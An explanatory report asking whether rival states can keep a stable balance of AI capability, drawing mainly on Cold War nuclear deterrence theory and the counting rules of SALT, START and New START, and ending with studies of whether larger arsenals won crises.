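# Whether rival states can hold a stable balance of AI capability

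## What parity, balance and stability mean

A balance of AI capability is a distribution of artificial-intelligence power among rival states in which none can impose its will on another. The idea and its vocabulary come from the nuclear strategy of the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each had enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other and negotiated over roughly equal numbers of launchers and warheads. Today the United States and China compete to build the most capable AI systems, and in 2026 their governments also agreed to a dialogue about AI. It is unclear whether anyone can compare the two countries' AI strength, whether equality would last, or whether deterrence works when each side must guess the other's strength.

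### Deterrence, first strike and second strike

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the would-be attacker that it would lose more than it could gain. A first strike is the attack that opens a nuclear war. Strategists worried most about a surprise first strike on the other side's bombers and missiles, because it might leave the victim unable to retaliate. A second strike is the victim's retaliation with whatever weapons survive.

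Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, an essay for the research institute RAND, argued that deterrence depends on the ability to strike back after an attack, not on matching the enemy's weapons. He was answering the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that attack would be folly even if the Soviet Union had ten thousand warheads, with a missile for each, and the United States had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that even if the ten bombers were kept at ten separate sites, in shelters strong enough to stand at the edge of a bomb crater, each would have about one chance in a million of surviving the attack on it. Survival was also only one of six requirements he listed. A retaliatory force had to run safely and affordably in peacetime, survive an attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the air defences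 and destroy a target that might have shelters of its own. A peacetime count of bombers therefore gives little idea of how many could retaliate successfully.

### Equal forces that are dangerous, unequal forces that are safe

Parity is rough equality between rivals on a stated measure. The measure matters because two states with the same number of missiles may have very different numbers of warheads. Rivals can also have parity without either being safe. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated this with gunfighters in the Old West. If two men have identical revolvers, each can kill the other, but whoever shoots first probably lives. Each therefore has a reason to draw early, and more reason if he suspects the other man is thinking the same thing. Schelling (1980) argued in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that deterrence came from the assurance that both men would live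 long enough to shoot back, not from "the sheer equality or symmetry in the situation."

Unequal forces can be safe for the same reason. Schelling reckoned that 200 bombers protected from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with only a 10 per cent chance of surviving, since 200 are left to retaliate in either case. If one state keeps 200 missiles on submarines that its rival cannot find, and the rival keeps 2,000 on equally well-hidden submarines, neither can disarm the other or gain anything by hurrying to attack, despite the ten-to-one ratio.

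That is crisis stability: neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. *The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War* puts it into symbols. Let D1 be the damage that the United States could do to the Soviet Union by striking first with everything, and D2 the damage it could still do after absorbing a Soviet attack on its forces. The difference, D1 − D2, is the American penalty for waiting. Let d1 and d2 be the same quantities for the Soviet side. Instability is then the product of the two penalties:

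(D1 − D2) × (d1 − d2)

The scores below are invented, to show how the formula behaves.

| Case | D1 | D2 | d1 | d2 | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American monopoly | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal, exposed forces | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 8,100 |
| Unequal, well-hidden forces | 100 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

The equal forces come out as the least stable. The monopoly comes out as stable because the formula multiplies the two sides' penalties for waiting, and the product is zero if either side loses nothing by waiting. The formula therefore measures only the mutual fear of being second and leaves out a strong state's ability to dictate terms to a weak one. Under the monopoly there was crisis stability without a balance, because the Soviet Union had no nuclear answer to an American threat. In the last row, the weaker side can still do terrible damage after any attack, so there is crisis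 stability and, as far as nuclear threats go, a balance, although there is no parity.

Calculations like this one cover only the hardware. In *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, Acton (2013) calls the hardware condition first-strike stability and considers it necessary but not sufficient for crisis stability. Cold War modellers concentrated on silo hardness and missile accuracy partly because they could quantify them. Panic, bad advice and misread signals were hard to quantify but could also start a war. Acton therefore defines a crisis as stable when neither side has, or believes it has, a reason to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to.

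Arms-race stability concerns the years before a crisis, and it holds when neither side gains much by building more. Schelling's arithmetic shows how it can differ from parity. Suppose a state needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each incoming missile has an even chance of destroying the missile it targets. An attacker who fires one missile at each target destroys half of them on average, and a further round halves what remains.

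| Defender's missiles | Attacker must fire about | Ratio of attacker's missiles to defender's |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 1 to 1 |
| 400 | 800 | 2 to 1 |
| 800 | 2,400 | 3 to 1 |

An attacker needs about N × log₂(N/100) missiles to cut a rival's force from N to 100, the minimum the rival needs. Two rivals with 200 missiles each have parity, but either could already cut the other to 100, so a few secret extra missiles would be enough to push the other below that minimum. Two rivals with 800 each also have parity, but either would have to triple its force to cut the other to 100, and would probably give up the idea. The example assumes that the attacker fires all its missiles at once or cannot see which targets it has already hit, and that each missile can destroy at most one other. Schelling thought the example too simplified to be a strong argument for arms races, but it shows that cutting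 both sides to equal, lower numbers can make both less safe.

Acton thinks the same fear of attack undermines both kinds of stability, but over different lengths of time. A government that expects an attack within the hour may launch its weapons. If it has days, it may disperse them, and if it has years, it may build more. Soviet conduct in 1962 falls between these cases. Early that year, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, learned that the United States had examined a plan for a first strike during the Berlin crisis of the previous summer. Acton says this helped prompt him to send existing missiles to Cuba, which was meant to strengthen a weak position but caused another crisis.

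Sufficiency means having enough to deter a rival, whether or not one has as much as the rival. A state that needs 100 surviving missiles and is sure of keeping 100 has sufficiency even if its opponent owns 1,000. In January 1969, President Richard Nixon told reporters that he thought sufficiency "a better term, actually, than either superiority or parity", as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decade of Détente* recounts. His administration's statement of the policy, *The Doctrine of Strategic Sufficiency*, defined the word militarily as being able to inflict enough damage to deter an attack, and politically as having forces large enough that nobody could coerce the United States or its allies. The doctrine also implied a limit on American forces, since they should not look to Moscow like preparation for a disarming attack.

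Sufficiency makes equal numbers less important, but its political meaning keeps them relevant. If a state wants to keep a rival from underestimating its resolve, it matters how the rival thinks the two arsenals compare, even when the smaller one could do all the damage that deterrence requires.

Strategists usually use "strategic stability" to mean crisis stability and arms-race stability together, but governments use the phrase loosely. Acton reports that much of the Chinese literature treats balance and symmetry as part of its meaning. Some Chinese writers concluded that the classic concept could not apply directly to relations with a stronger United States. This report defines stability separately from symmetry. American and Chinese officials could agree that they want stability in AI and still disagree about whether it requires China to catch up with the United States.

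### Four terms from AI

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from a huge collection of numbers, called weights, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Developers set the weights by training the model, which means running it on large amounts of text, images and practice problems and adjusting the weights slightly each time to improve its outputs. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file and enough suitable chips can run the model. Unlike a warhead, a model can be duplicated by copying a file, and the copy works exactly as well as the original.

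A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models in existence at a given time. A model can lose this label without changing, when someone else releases a better one.

Compute is the processing used to train or run AI. Engineers measure it in arithmetic operations, chips or electrical power. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15 per cent. GPUs are the chips that do most AI work, and a cluster is a large group of them working together. The two countries were far from parity by this measure, but it is much harder to say how far apart that puts them in what their AI can do.

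A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as a few hundred mathematics problems or programming jobs, with a rule for scoring them. Testers give the same tasks to several models and compare the results. A benchmark score is a proxy, something people can measure in place of the capability they care about. A general who wants to know whether AI would help win a war learns only a little from a mathematics score.

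### The argument that no AI balance can be stable

The pessimistic case has six premises and a conclusion.

1. Nuclear stability rested on parity.
2. Parity needs an agreed unit of account.
3. AI capability has no such unit.
4. AI changes faster than agreements can.
5. A small lead in AI grows.
6. Deterrence needs a shared picture of strength.

Therefore no stable balance of AI capability can exist.

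The premise about parity owes much of its appeal to timing. According to the State Department's history of the period, Nixon found on taking office in 1969 that the Soviet Union had reached rough strategic parity, and the first treaty limits on the two arsenals followed in 1972. Arbatov (2022) recalls that the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of the 1970s also worked with a notion of "equality and equal security", which he calls amorphous and subjective, and that negotiators in the late 1980s meant "strategic stability" to replace it. The *Soviet-United States Joint Statement* (1990) emphasises survivable weapons and removing incentives for a first strike, and does not mention equal numbers. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* finds that the idea of stability through mutual vulnerability already underlay the 1972 agreements. The premise is therefore contestable even as a description of what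 the negotiators were trying to do.

Rivals can call themselves equal only if they count the same things in the same way. This requires a counting rule, which is an agreed convention for what counts as one unit and how many units are attributed to each system. An inspector can point to a missile, but with AI it is not obvious whether the unit should be a model, a chip, a benchmark score or something else.

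The worry about speed is older than modern AI. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, a 1960 essay reprinted in *Daedalus*, Schelling (2005) warned that the strategic reasoning behind any arms agreement goes out of date quickly. A satellite that both sides welcome because it warns of attack may turn out a year later to be an excellent aid to targeting. The superpowers signed treaties anyway, so rapid change alone cannot rule out agreements. The worry has to be that AI moves faster than weapons technology did, and by enough to prevent them. It also rests on the assumption that a balance needs an agreement. In Acton's judgement, the survivable forces that the superpowers first built unilaterally did more for crisis stability than anything they negotiated.

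The claim that a lead grows depends on AI helping to build better AI. Segal writes that the countries behind may never catch up if advanced models speed up AI development and that development still demands enormous amounts of energy, chips and capital. He is writing about middle powers such as India and Japan, whereas the claim that a lead grows is about the two leading countries and leaves out his conditions.

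Deterrence depends on what the attacker believes. Schelling wanted each side to be able to retaliate, to know that the other could, and to know that this was common knowledge. The uncertainty that matters is the attacker's uncertainty about retaliation. Wohlstetter complained about commentators who took comfort from uncertainty in general, since an American planner's ignorance of Soviet missile accuracy would do nothing to deter Moscow. With AI, governments may also be uncertain about their own strength. Segal observes that the private companies that build the best models hold most of the knowledge of what those models can do, so a government may misjudge its own capability as well as its rival's.

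The premises about parity, the unit of account and the missing unit form a single argument, which fails if any one of them is false. The other premises are separate arguments against a stable balance. Speed and growing leads would erode a balance even if the rivals had managed to measure it, and mutual misjudgement could undo deterrence even between exact equals. All of these arguments depend on the assumption that nuclear weapons are a good enough guide to AI.

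Rejecting a premise therefore weakens the argument without proving that a balance is possible. Suppose nuclear stability never needed parity because it rested on submarines that nobody could find. The lack of a unit for measuring AI capability would then matter much less, but someone would still have to identify what could serve the same purpose as the submarines for a state with weaker AI.

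## How the United States and the Soviet Union counted nuclear forces

The United States and the Soviet Union had no natural unit of nuclear strength either. Between 1972 and 2010, their negotiators (Russia's after 1991) first counted missile launchers, then launchers and bombers together, then an agreed number of warheads for each type of missile, and finally the warheads actually mounted on missiles. Each unit was a proxy for the damage a force could do, and much of the treaties' text consists of rules for counting real arsenals in these units.

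### Launchers

A launcher is whatever fires the missile, usually a concrete silo in the ground or a tube in a submarine. Launchers suited the first agreement because satellites could detect them, whereas a missile in a warehouse is much harder to find. A silo takes months to dig and cannot move, and a missile submarine has to be built in a shipyard.

The Interim Agreement of May 1972, reached in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), froze launchers for intercontinental and submarine missiles at about the numbers each side had built or begun. This left the Soviet Union with more of these launchers than the United States. The agreement did not cover bombers, in which the United States was well ahead, or limit how many warheads a missile could carry.

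The lack of a warhead limit soon became a problem. Engineers had worked out how to put several warheads, called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), on one missile and aim each at a different target. Once MIRVs were in service, one launcher could account for one warhead or ten, and a country could multiply its warheads without building new silos.

### Equal totals and the type rule

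In November 1974 President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed in Vladivostok on the outline of a second treaty. Its main terms, according to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)*, limited each side to 2,400 delivery vehicles (land-based missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers), of which no more than 1,320 could have MIRVs. Including bombers made an equal ceiling easier to accept, because American bombers partly offset the Soviet lead in missiles. The 1,320 limit partly accounted for multiple warheads without requiring anyone to count them.

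Brezhnev and President Jimmy Carter signed the SALT II treaty in June 1979. The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, available in full from the American Presidency Project, starts from the 2,400 ceiling and lowers it to 2,250 in 1981. The limit of 1,320 applied to launchers for MIRVed missiles plus bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles, pilotless weapons that fly like small aircraft. Of those 1,320, at most 1,200 could be MIRVed missile launchers, with no more than 820 on land. Otherwise each side chose its own mix. Both governments also declared the forces they had on the day of signing.

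| Declared on 18 June 1979 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| of these, for MIRVed missiles | 550 | 608 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 950 |
| of these, for MIRVed missiles | 496 | 144 |
| Heavy bombers | 573 | 156 |
| Total delivery vehicles | 2,283 | 2,504 |

The Soviet Union would have had to remove 254 delivery vehicles to get down to 2,250, and the United States 33. The treaty never entered into force, because Carter asked the Senate to delay it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Each government still said it would comply as long as the other did, and President Ronald Reagan did not abandon the limits until May 1986.

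The sub-limits required each side to know which of the other's missiles had MIRVs, but a satellite cannot see under a missile's nose cone. The negotiators therefore agreed to count launchers by type. If either side had developed and tested a launcher for a MIRVed missile, every launcher of that type counted as a MIRV launcher. A missile type counted as MIRVed once it had flown with two or more independently aimed warheads, even if it had also flown with one. The Soviet RS-18 had flown both ways, so a silo built for it counted against the MIRV limits even if the missile inside had a single warhead.

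The rule deliberately counted some launchers as more dangerous than they were, since the alternative was to trust the owner's word. One agreed interpretation in the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, applied the same approach to whole areas. It counted every intercontinental missile launcher around Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, in the Soviet Union, as a MIRV launcher. Any launchers for MIRVed missiles that either side later built or converted had to look different from other launchers on the outside.

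A MIRV launcher still counted as one launcher however many warheads its missile carried. SALT II therefore limited each existing type of land-based missile to the largest number of warheads it had carried in tests. That was ten for the Soviet RS-20 and seven for the American Minuteman III, although the United States had never deployed a Minuteman III with more than three and promised not to. The limit for submarine missiles was fourteen, which the American Poseidon had reached.

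The treaty relied on "national technical means" for verification, the diplomatic term for satellites and other ways of watching from a distance. Neither side was allowed to interfere with the other's satellites or put shelters over its own silos that hampered inspection from above. Neither was allowed to encrypt the radio data from its test flights if doing so impeded verification. Counting launchers works only if each launcher has one missile, so the treaty also barred both sides from storing spare missiles at launch sites and developing ways to reload silos quickly.

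### Attributed warheads and throw-weight

START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, made the warhead the main unit. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty* limits each side to 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, of which no more than 4,900 could be on ballistic missiles. The two sides declared a number of warheads for each existing missile type in a memorandum, and every deployed missile of that type counted as that many warheads, however many it actually carried. The treaty allowed 154 heavy land-based missiles with 1,540 warheads in total, or ten each.

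The rules counted a new type of missile as carrying the largest number of warheads it had carried in a flight test. The negotiators foresaw that a country might practice releasing more warheads than it actually dropped, so the rules counted simulated releases too.

They also worried about throw-weight, roughly the weight a missile can deliver towards its targets, including the warheads, the device that aims and releases them, and any decoys. The large Soviet missiles could lift more than most American ones. American critics of the earlier agreements had argued that equal numbers of launchers hid this advantage, since spare lifting power could later be used for extra warheads. START I limited the total throw-weight of each side's deployed missiles to 3,600 metric tons. It also set a minimum number of warheads that each missile of most new types would be counted as carrying. This minimum was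 40 per cent of the throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest warhead tested on that type, rounded down. For example, a missile with a throw-weight of 4,000 kilograms and a lightest warhead of 300 kilograms would have been counted as carrying at least five warheads, even if it had only ever flown with three.

A country could reduce the number of warheads counted on a few existing types of missile, by up to 1,250 warheads in all. For most types, if it took more than two warheads off a missile, it had to destroy the platform that held them and install a new one, which made it harder to put the warheads back.

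Bombers had their own counting rules. An American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads and a Soviet one as eight. Above 150 such American bombers or 180 Soviet ones, each additional bomber counted as the number of missiles it was equipped to carry. A bomber that carried only other nuclear weapons counted as one warhead. These negotiated numbers undercounted bomber weapons, since SALT II had allowed existing bombers to be equipped for up to twenty cruise missiles.

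### Actual warheads, except on bombers

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in April 2010, counted the warheads actually on each deployed missile instead of the number declared for its type. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019), each side could have up to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 launchers and bombers including those not deployed, and 1,550 deployed warheads. A missile with three warheads counted as three, even if its type had flown with seven. This was practical only because inspectors could check the count. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, and in ten of them it could count the warheads on deployed missiles.

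Each heavy bomber counted as one warhead, so a base with 22 B-52 bombers and hundreds of bombs and cruise missiles would count as 22 warheads. In a 2010 analysis, the nuclear-weapons researcher Hans Kristensen called this a "fake" counting rule, since American and Russian bombers could carry between 6 and 20 weapons each. American officials told him they had wanted to count the real weapons, but Russia would not allow inspections of the storage bunkers at its bomber bases.

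Kristensen applied the new rules to the forces of the time. The American total fell from about 2,100 warheads to 1,650 and the Russian total from about 2,600 to 1,740. The rules therefore left out about 1,310 warheads, more than Britain, China, France, India, Israel and Pakistan had combined. He still thought the treaty was worth ratifying, mainly for its inspections.

### One force, three totals

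Suppose the United States has 100 silo missiles with one warhead each, 100 silo missiles of a type tested with ten warheads but now carrying five, and 100 submarine missiles of a type tested with eight but now carrying four. It also has 50 bombers, each with 16 long-range nuclear cruise missiles stored at its base. These numbers are invented. Suppose also that START I's declared number of warheads for each missile type is the number tested.

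| Part of the force | SALT II | START I | New START | Weapons available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 single-warhead silo missiles | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 silo missiles, tested with 10, carrying 5 | 100 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| 100 submarine missiles, tested with 8, carrying 4 | 100 | 800 | 400 | 400 |
| 50 bombers with 16 cruise missiles each | 50 | 500 | 50 | 800 |
| Total | 350 | 2,400 | 1,050 | 1,800 |

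The force can use 1,800 weapons, but none of the treaties' counting rules produces that total. Under SALT II, it counts as 350 delivery vehicles, 250 of which also fall under the limit for MIRVed missiles and bombers with cruise missiles. Under START I, it counts as 2,400 warheads, because the treaty overcounts the warheads on the missiles and undercounts the weapons on the bombers. Under New START, it counts as 1,050 warheads, a total that includes every missile warhead but leaves out 750 of the 800 bomber weapons.

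If the same force belonged to the Soviet Union, its bombers would count as eight warheads each under START I, and the START I total would drop to 2,300. If the United States filled the empty places on its missiles, the New START total would rise from 1,050 to 1,950, while the other two totals would stay the same. START I already counted those places as if they were full. Leaving them out of the New START count suited the United States in 2010 because it had many of them and a large reserve of warheads to fill them.

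Comparing limits from different treaties is therefore risky. The U.S. State Department's *Central Warhead and Delivery Vehicle Limits of the New START Treaty* (2010) described the new warhead limit as 74 per cent below START I's. Between the same two treaties, the warhead count for the force in the example falls by 56 per cent even though its weapons stay the same.

### Four tests of a usable unit

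The treaties suggest four tests for any unit that rivals might use to compare their strength.

1. The unit tracks what matters.
2. The rival can see it.
3. It means the same on both sides.
4. It changes slowly.

No unit for counting nuclear forces passed every test. Launchers were easy to see but revealed little about the warheads, which were closer to what mattered but harder to see. As a compromise, START I counted a declared number of warheads for each type of missile, because inspectors and satellites could identify a missile's type more easily than they could count the warheads on every missile.

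The SALT II declarations show how badly launcher counts could miss growth in striking power. Between November 1978 and June 1979, the Soviet total stayed at 2,504 delivery vehicles, while the number of launchers for MIRVed missiles, which carry several warheads each, rose by 48. Counting warheads would have shown this growth, but it would still have treated a warhead in an exposed silo as equal to one on a hidden submarine. None of the treaties counted the warheads that would survive an attack, though Wohlstetter thought deterrence depended on them.

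Cruise missiles were especially hard to count, because nobody can tell from a photograph how far one will fly. SALT II set the threshold for long-range missiles at 600 kilometres. If either side tested a cruise missile beyond that distance, all missiles of its type counted as long-range, and a shorter-range type was exempt only if it looked different from the outside. START I also had to distinguish nuclear from conventional cruise missiles. It treated every long-range air-launched type first tested on a heavy bomber before 1989 as nuclear, and required later conventional types to be distinguishable from the nuclear ones.

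The two countries could disagree even when they were counting large objects. In July 1990, after more than a decade of counting by the SALT II rules, the Soviet defence ministry said the Soviet Union had 2,484 delivery vehicles, while the United States claimed it had 2,580. The gap was under 4 per cent, too small to hide a force that could disarm the other side but large enough for a dispute about compliance. In 1984 the United States had also accused the Soviet Union of breaking its commitments by encrypting data from missile tests, which made it harder for the Americans to work out what the missiles could do.

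Geography made it difficult for a count of nuclear forces to mean the same thing on both sides. An American aircraft based in Europe could reach the Soviet Union, while a Soviet aircraft with the same range could not reach the United States from home. The negotiators discussed whether to count these forward-based American systems, but SALT II's list of existing heavy bombers included only the B-52 and B-1 on the American side. The Americans had a similar complaint about a Soviet bomber known in the West as the Backfire, which SALT II left out because of Soviet commitments about its future range and production. Brezhnev gave Carter a written statement that the Soviet Union would not give the Backfire the ability to strike the United States, including by refuelling it in flight, and confirmed that production would not exceed 30 a year. Carter said the United States was entering the agreement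 on the basis of those commitments.

It helped that nuclear forces changed slowly. Silos, submarines and bombers took years to build, and the treaties slowed change further. SALT II allowed each side one new type of light land-based missile and limited how far it could enlarge existing silos. A missile counted as new if its length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5 per cent from that of an existing missile, or if it had a different number of stages or type of fuel. Each side also had to report changes in its numbers to a joint commission at least twice a year.

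Some weapons changed too fast for the counting rules. In November 1978 the United States had no bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles, and by the following June it had three. By the end of 1989 such bombers and MIRVed launchers together exceeded the 1,320 limit by 61. The negotiators had only postponed the problem of cruise missiles on ships or land-based launchers with a protocol that barred their deployment until the end of 1981. New START had a similar problem by 2019, when Russia was developing new kinds of strategic weapons and argued that some of them did not meet the treaty's definitions of a missile launcher or heavy bomber. Russia agreed that two others, a new ten-warhead missile and a missile-launched manoeuvrable glider called Avangard, would count.

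The two governments agreed on limits despite these failures. They supplemented the counting units with assumptions, separate promises and technical definitions, and accepted some large errors. New START's bomber rule was off by hundreds of warheads on each side, but both sides knew this and could estimate the error.

### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no agreement limiting American or Russian nuclear forces has replaced it. President Vladimir Putin had proposed that both countries keep to the treaty's limits for another year, but President Donald Trump did not respond, according to Gulf Today's *Xi and Putin condemn America's irresponsible n-policy at summit* (2026). Two days after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in the arms control podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. The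 Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Садитесь, тройка!*, later reported that the two countries had no unofficial understanding and were not negotiating new limits. Some Cold War agreements to prevent accidents and misunderstandings remained in force, but they do not limit weapons.

The main obstacle for the United States is that New START did not include China. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued in February that limits on American and Russian forces alone could no longer provide stability, because China was expanding its arsenal quickly and secretively. CGSR, a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, summarises his article in its *Annotated Bibliography* (2026). China replied that its forces were on a "totally different scale" and that it would not join disarmament talks at this stage, according to Naharnet's *US urges new three-way nuclear deal with Russia and China*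 (2026). Russia wanted Britain and France included. The Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026) reports that the Pentagon put the Chinese arsenal at more than 600 operational warheads, compared with estimates of more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and China's Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration set no dates or procedures for it, as Rotativo's *Una guerra nuclear no puede ganarse, firman China, EU y Rusia* (2026) notes. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that all three might eventually agree to stay below New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It cites Jeffrey Lewis's view that China would be unlikely to exceed that number even if it put a missile in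 every launcher it has. China could therefore accept the same limit without matching the other two countries' forces, though the proposal would not count warheads.

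## Whether nuclear stability depended on equal numbers

It is hard to tell from the Cold War whether equal numbers of nuclear weapons kept the peace. The treaties set equal ceilings for both sides from SALT II onwards, and the Cold War ended without a nuclear war. But the Soviet Union reached rough parity in the late 1960s, at about the time it acquired large forces that could survive an attack, so the effect of parity is hard to separate from the effect of survivable forces. Better evidence comes from working through a hypothetical attack, from China's long experience with a small arsenal, and from studies of which states got their way in crises.

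### The case for equal numbers

The Interim Agreement of 1972 allowed the Soviet Union about 2,350 missile launchers and the United States about 1,700. When Congress approved the agreement, it adopted an amendment by Senator Henry Jackson asking the president to seek a later treaty that would not hold American intercontinental forces to lower limits than Soviet ones. The equal ceiling that Ford and Brezhnev accepted at Vladivostok in 1974 met that request.

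The Pentagon called its goal essential equivalence. James Schlesinger, defence secretary under Nixon and Ford, used the term for rough equality overall, in which the Soviet Union could have larger missiles if the United States had better bombers or more accurate warheads. Harold Brown, who held the post under Carter, wanted American forces not to be inferior, and also not to look inferior, because allies and opponents might judge the balance by the visible totals.

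Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate SALT I, made the most detailed case that a Soviet advantage would be dangerous. In "Deterring Our Deterrent", published in *Foreign Policy* in the winter of 1976–77, he imagined a Soviet attack on American missile silos and bomber bases that spared the cities. The president would still have submarines, but their missiles were too inaccurate to destroy Soviet silos. He could retaliate against Soviet cities, but the Soviet Union would have enough missiles in reserve to destroy American cities in return, so he might choose not to retaliate. Nitze thought the Soviet Union could benefit without carrying out this attack. If both governments could foresee how it would end, Moscow would take more risks in a crisis and Washington would give way sooner.

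### What an attack on silos would leave

Nitze's scenario depends on how many missiles an attacker must use to destroy the other side's. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at.

If each side has 1,000 missiles with one warhead each, an attacker that fires all of them destroys 800 silos. It then has no missiles left, and its victim has 200. A smaller attack does not help, because an attacker that fires 500 missiles keeps 500 and leaves its victim with 600.

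If every missile instead carries ten warheads, the attacker can fire 200 missiles and aim two warheads at each silo. A silo survives both with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, so the attack destroys 96 per cent of the silos. The attacker has 800 missiles left and the victim has 40.

| | One warhead per missile | Ten warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles the attacker fires | 1,000 | 200 |
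| Silos destroyed | 800 | 960 |
| Attacker's missiles left | 0 | 800 |
| Victim's missiles left | 200 | 40 |
| Victim's warheads left | 200 | 400 |

Both sides start with equal forces in each case, but only the single-warhead forces are stable. In general, if each missile has m warheads and each warhead destroys a silo with probability p, an attacker that aims one warhead at each silo destroys m × p missiles for every missile it fires. It gains on its rival whenever m × p is greater than 1. Two warheads per missile are enough if p is 0.8, but an attacker with inaccurate warheads and a p of 0.1 needs more than ten. MIRVs and better accuracy were therefore much more dangerous together than separately, and a treaty that only equalised the number of launchers limited neither. The START II treaty of 1993, which never entered into force, would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads.

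The calculation assumes that every missile works, that the first explosion at a silo does not destroy the second warhead on its way in, and that the victim waits for the attack to land. A state that launched on warning would get its missiles out before they were destroyed, but it would have only minutes to decide and could start a war over a false alarm.

Submarines change the result more than any of these. Suppose each side also has ten submarines at sea that the other cannot find, each carrying 16 missiles with eight warheads apiece. The victim's submarines add 1,280 warheads to what it has left, so in the ten-warhead case it can retaliate with 1,680 instead of 400. The attacker's 800 remaining silo missiles are no use against them. The silos are as exposed as before, but destroying them no longer comes close to disarming the victim.

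### Why extra warheads add little

Even without submarines, the victim in the ten-warhead case has 400 warheads left, twice as many as in the supposedly stable case. Nitze would have compared those 400 with the attacker's remaining 8,000, while his critics would have asked what they could do to the attacker's cities.

At a Moscow press conference in July 1974, Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, made the critics' point by asking what strategic superiority meant at such high numbers, and "What do you do with it?" He later disowned the remark, but the political scientist Robert Jervis developed the argument in "Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter" (1979–80). Jervis reasoned that a tank's value depends on how many tanks the enemy has, because tanks fight tanks. Missiles, by contrast, can reach cities without first defeating the enemy's missiles. Once a state is sure it can destroy its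 rival's cities after any attack, more warheads add almost nothing to the threat, whatever the rival owns.

The Pentagon's own figures from the 1960s support him. Analysts under Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, estimated that 400 one-megaton warheads delivered on the Soviet Union would destroy about 76 per cent of its industry. Doubling the number to 800 raised the estimate to 77 per cent. Estimated deaths rose more, from about 30 per cent of the population to 39, but it is hard to imagine a Soviet leader who would accept losing 30 per cent and not 39.

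This does not fully answer Nitze, who doubted the president's will to retaliate rather than his ability to do damage. But the Soviet leaders would have had to stake their country on the president not retaliating after an attack on American silos that, by some official American estimates, could have killed up to 20 million people, mostly through fallout. Nitze's argument required them to be confident that he would hold back, whereas Jervis thought they could not be, and that this uncertainty was enough to deter them.

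China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 and kept a small arsenal for decades, with perhaps a couple of hundred warheads when the superpowers each had tens of thousands. Until well into the 2000s it had only about 20 missiles able to reach most of the United States. Neither superpower attacked China. An American or Soviet planner might have expected to destroy most of the Chinese force but could not be sure of destroying all of it.

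This is weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody knows whether either superpower would have attacked a China without nuclear weapons, and China did come under nuclear pressure in 1969, when the Soviet Union hinted after border clashes that it might strike Chinese nuclear sites, and China agreed to talks. China's force was then both tiny and exposed, so the episode does not show whether it needed more weapons or better-protected ones. China has since built many more warheads. Its leaders may want a force that can survive better American sensors and precise weapons and get through missile defences, or they may want the standing of a larger arsenal.

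### Whether larger arsenals won crises

If Nitze was right, the state with more nuclear weapons should tend to get its way. Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, found that it does. He treated a crisis as a contest in which each side raises the shared risk of nuclear war until one backs down. A state with the larger arsenal expects to suffer less if war comes, so it will run a greater risk. Kroenig tested this on 26 confrontations between nuclear-armed states in 20 crises between 1946 and 2001, recording each from both sides for 52 observations. States with larger arsenals were more likely to win, even after he controlled for conventional strength. A later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, uses a data set of the same size and describes states with larger arsenals as over ten times more likely to achieve their basic goals.

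Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013) reanalysed Kroenig's 2013 data in a draft paper, *Survivability not Superiority*, without changing any of the historical judgements. The two records of each confrontation are not independent, because if the United States won, for example, the Soviet Union did not. Kroenig had tried to allow for this by grouping the records, but a coding error produced 17 groups instead of 26. His p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if superiority had no effect, was 0.003. Correcting the error and using a standard adjustment raised it to 0.039, and a method better suited to small samples raised it to 0.072, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

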